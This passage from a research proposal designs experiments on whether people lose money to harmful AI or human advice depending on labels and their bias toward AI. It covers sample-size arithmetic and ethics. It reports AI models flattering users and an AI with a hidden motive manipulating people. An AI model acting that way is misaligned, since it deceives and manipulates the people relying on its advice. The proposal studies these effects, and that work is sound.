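Another 4,204 people receive written recommendations on the same savings task. Humans wrote half of the recommendations and an AI wrote the other half, and each set includes good and harmful advice. Each participant sees recommendations from only one source, under one label. For some participants the label is false, so they see AI advice labelled as human or human advice labelled as AI.

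The study again measures money lost. The main question is how much more people lose to a harmful AI when it is labelled as human, and whether this extra loss grows with their bias score, as the reasoning in the theory section implies. The condition with human-written advice labelled as AI tests the opposite lie, such as the shop that presents a manager's picks as an algorithm's.

The main weakness is that participants may not believe the labels. In the last of Jones's experiments, people chatted with "an advisor" who was either an AI or another participant, and nobody told them which. Of those who had talked to the AI, 94% recognised it. Its messages were about four times as long as a person's, which may be how they could tell. A false human label on a live chatbot would therefore fool few people, so Study 3 uses short written recommendations of equal length. Researchers should also ask participants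 at the end who they think wrote the advice.

(People were much worse at recognising a person. Of those who had talked to a human, 53% thought it was an AI.)

### Study 4: an AI that agrees

Study 4 tests whether people drop their doubts when an AI agrees with them. In the first half, 4,204 participants answer 40 yes-or-no questions and say how confident they are. They then see an adviser's answers, labelled as human or AI, and may change their own.

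The adviser can agree with the participant more or less often without its accuracy changing. Suppose the participant gets 24 of the 40 questions right, and so do both advisers below.

| Adviser | Both right | Both wrong | Only adviser right | Only participant right | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Contrary | 10 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

When either adviser disagrees with the participant, it is right half the time, so following it in those cases neither helps nor hurts on average. When the participant and the contrary adviser agree, their answer is right 83% of the time (10 of 12), compared with 63% (20 of 32) for the agreeable adviser. A well-calibrated person would therefore gain more confidence from the contrary adviser's agreement.

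The study would measure the change in confidence and whether participants keep the adviser for a final paid round. It would mainly test whether agreement affects these outcomes more under the AI label than under the human label, especially among people with high bias scores. Jones and colleagues had their adviser agree with each participant on two of the first four questions and disagree on the other two. This kept agreement from distorting their results, but it also meant they could not measure its effect.

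Study 4's main weakness is that it probably understates the danger. A real flatterer not only gives matching answers but also praises the user's reasoning and leaves out objections.

### Study 5: months of ordinary use

For six months, 3,000 people in three countries would share their conversations with AI assistants. They would take the bias test at the start and fill in an attitude scale each month. Once a week they would report which advice they acted on, including advice from friends and professionals. Specialists would check a sample of the advice that has a verifiable answer, such as a tax deadline, a drug dose or the price of a flight.

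The outcomes are the share of wrong advice that people follow and the losses that result. The main comparison is between people with high and low bias scores. The monthly answers also show whether people follow more wrong advice after their distrust fades.

Wrong advice may be rare, so finding it could take specialists thousands of hours. If each participant gets 10 checkable pieces of advice a month and 5% are wrong, each will see only three wrong pieces in six months. To find all 9,000 wrong pieces among 3,000 participants, the specialists would have to check 180,000 pieces, which would take 15,000 hours at five minutes each. Checking one piece in six would take 2,500 hours but would find only about one wrong piece for every two participants.

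Software could flag advice worth checking, but studies would still need to record what people did. In Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues' *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people talked to an AI that in some conditions had a hidden motive. Several automated tests for manipulative language predicted little or nothing about how far people's beliefs moved.

Researchers should report losses per person as well as per piece of advice, because a sceptic who never consults an AI can't lose money to one.

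The main weakness of Study 5 is that researchers don't assign the attitudes, the advice or the errors. People who distrust AI may ask it only easy questions, and the most distrustful are unlikely to share their conversations with researchers. The study can show whether the results of the other four resemble everyday life, but it can't establish causes on its own.

### How many people the studies need

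With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / *d*²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 1.282 to a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. For a small effect of 0.20, this gives about 526 people per group, or 1,052 in total. Study 2 needs twice as many because it also has groups with an honest partner.

Most of the important questions are about interactions, meaning whether one effect depends on something else. Suppose the AI label reduces reliance on harmful advice by 0.20 among strongly biased people and has no effect on the others. The interaction is then 0.20. Its estimate combines the random error of four groups instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and a two-by-two design needs about 1,051 people per cell, or 4,204 in all.

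That example is optimistic. If the label also reduced reliance by 0.10 among the less biased people, the interaction would be only 0.10. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so the study would need about 16,800.

The numbers are similar when researchers keep bias as a continuous score. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 between bias and losses takes about 1,050 people who all get harmful advice from an AI. Detecting a difference of 0.10 in that correlation between the AI and human labels takes about 2,100 people per label, and Study 1's total is based on this figure. If a fifth of participants don't return after four weeks, researchers have to recruit about 5,250 at the start.

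An unreliable bias score makes this worse. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. The bias score is a difference between two averages, and subtracting removes much of what they have in common but none of their random error. If each average has a reliability of 0.8 and they correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference is

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

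A true correlation of 0.10 would then appear as about 0.07, and every sample for Study 1 would have to double. Asking participants to rate more than 20 pieces of advice would be much cheaper than recruiting another 4,200 people.

Few experiments have been this large. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, has about a 42% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 and a far lower chance of detecting an interaction. Godazgar and colleagues did plan for 90% power at 0.20. They set a target of 2,000 people because members of a bargaining group influence one another, so 2,000 people make up only about 666 independent groups.

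### Errors that could spoil the results

Many participants may never notice the label. If only 41.5% notice it, as in König and colleagues' experiment, the sample has to be 5.8 times as large to make up for those who miss it. A comparison that would otherwise need 526 people per group would need about 3,050.

Analysing only the participants who noticed the AI label can bias the results, because they are not a random selection. In König's experiment, those who noticed the label were less willing to share the text than those who missed it (3.34 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale). The label may have put them off, or they may have been more careful readers who share less anyway. A better method is to make participants confirm the label before the task begins, as Godazgar and her co-authors did, and then analyse everyone.

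The AI and human advisers also have to perform equally well, or comparing them reveals little about bias. In Jones's last experiment, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. But the human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The gap in persuasion therefore can't show what people thought of AI itself. Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which both partners had the same task, role and performance, and these criteria could also be used to design new studies.

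People may be careless with hypothetical stakes in a way they wouldn't be with their savings. But stakes do not affect every outcome equally. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, access to AI raised confidence by about 46 points without stakes and 36 points with them, but stakes did not significantly change how much AI access reduced accuracy. Jones and colleagues did not pay for correct answers, so their participants may have had little reason to resist. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by contrast, people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Neither AI advice nor human advice changed their decisions.

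Dropout can make a label seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose 500 people see each label, and under each label 100 are sceptics who follow 20% of the advice while the other 400 follow 70%. The average is then 60% under both labels. If half of the sceptics under the AI label quit because they don't want to deal with an AI, the average under that label rises to about 64%, and the AI seems more persuasive than the human. Researchers should publish dropout separately for each label, which Godazgar and her co-authors did not do. Their study also lost 149 people only because someone else in the same group had left. Studies 1, 3 and 4 avoid this problem by having people take part alone.

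Commercial AI models can change or disappear during a study. Jones and colleagues began with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but used GPT-5 for the last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend, more often as a session went on, so participants who were meant to get harmful advice occasionally got a correction instead. Studies 1, 3 and 4 avoid both problems by using recommendations written in advance. Researchers who need live conversation could run a downloadable model, which its developer can't alter.

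Results from one country may not hold in another. Karpus and colleagues found that American and Japanese players treated a trusting AI very differently, and Akbulut and colleagues found that their AI's influence differed between Britain, the United States and India. Comparing a few countries can show that a result varies, but to explain why, researchers would need many more countries or measurements of the likely causes, such as how much people use AI at work.

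Researchers can analyse these studies in many ways, especially when there are several outcomes and several measures of attitude. So they should register the main comparison, the exclusions and the smallest effect that matters before collecting data.

### Deception and harmful advice

For ethical reasons, König and colleagues decided not to spread misinformation or attribute text to a source that had not written it. They acknowledge that their results therefore apply only to accurate information. A study of exploitation has to include some bad advice, but it can limit the harm and the deception.

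Study 1 could be run without mislabeling who gave the advice. The researchers could ask people and an AI to recommend savings plans, and keep only the cases where a person and the AI recommended the same one. They could then truthfully tell one participant that an AI recommended the plan and another that a person did. Some of these recommendations would be honest mistakes. To get advice with a motive behind it, the researchers could pay the human advisers a commission for promoting the worse plan and instruct the AI to promote it too. The drawback is that the selected advice would exclude errors that only a person or only an AI would make.

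Study 2 could likewise use the recorded choices of a real player who was reliable for a while and then kept the money, as long as the participant knows the choices are recorded.

Study 3 has to deceive some participants, because two of its four groups get false labels. Researchers could leave the AI's advice unlabelled instead of calling it human. Zhu and Molnar found that people treated unlabelled messages much like human ones, so this would measure most of the effect of concealment without an outright lie. The group that sees human advice labelled as AI would still need a false label.

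Promising participants that there will be no deception, as in the charity experiment, helps them believe the labels. Jones and colleagues instead warned people in the consent form that the study involved some deception. That respects participants more than saying nothing, but it may make them warier than they would be outside a study. Such a warning should be identical for both labels so that it can't create a difference between them.

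Avoiding harm to participants also limits what researchers can learn. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used decisions involving small amounts of real money. Shen and colleagues excluded topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, and note that their results may therefore understate the effects of manipulation in more serious situations. The savings task has a similar limit, but because its funds are fictional, participants don't leave with a false belief that could hurt them later.

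Participants who follow harmful advice still lose part of their bonus. The researchers could pay everyone the full bonus at the end, but announcing this beforehand would remove the stakes. Regular participants might also come to expect it, so the researchers should not invite the same people to a later study with the same payment rule.

Afterwards, participants need to know what happened and which advice was wrong. Jones and colleagues gave people every question they had answered, with the correct answer. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written text and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the researchers first revealed the AI's hidden motive and manipulative tactics, then had participants rate the advice again and answer questions about their attitudes to AI before giving them a full explanation. Study 1 could use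 this two-stage method to check whether the experiment makes people more hostile to AI, which may make them worse at using honest advice.

Study 5 involves no deception, but people's conversations with an AI often mention relatives, colleagues and patients who never agreed to take part, so software should remove names before anyone reads the conversations. The specialists may also discover that an AI has just recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. They would have to warn the participant immediately, even though the warning would prevent them from learning whether she would have taken it. They therefore need to check conversations within hours, not at the end of the six months.
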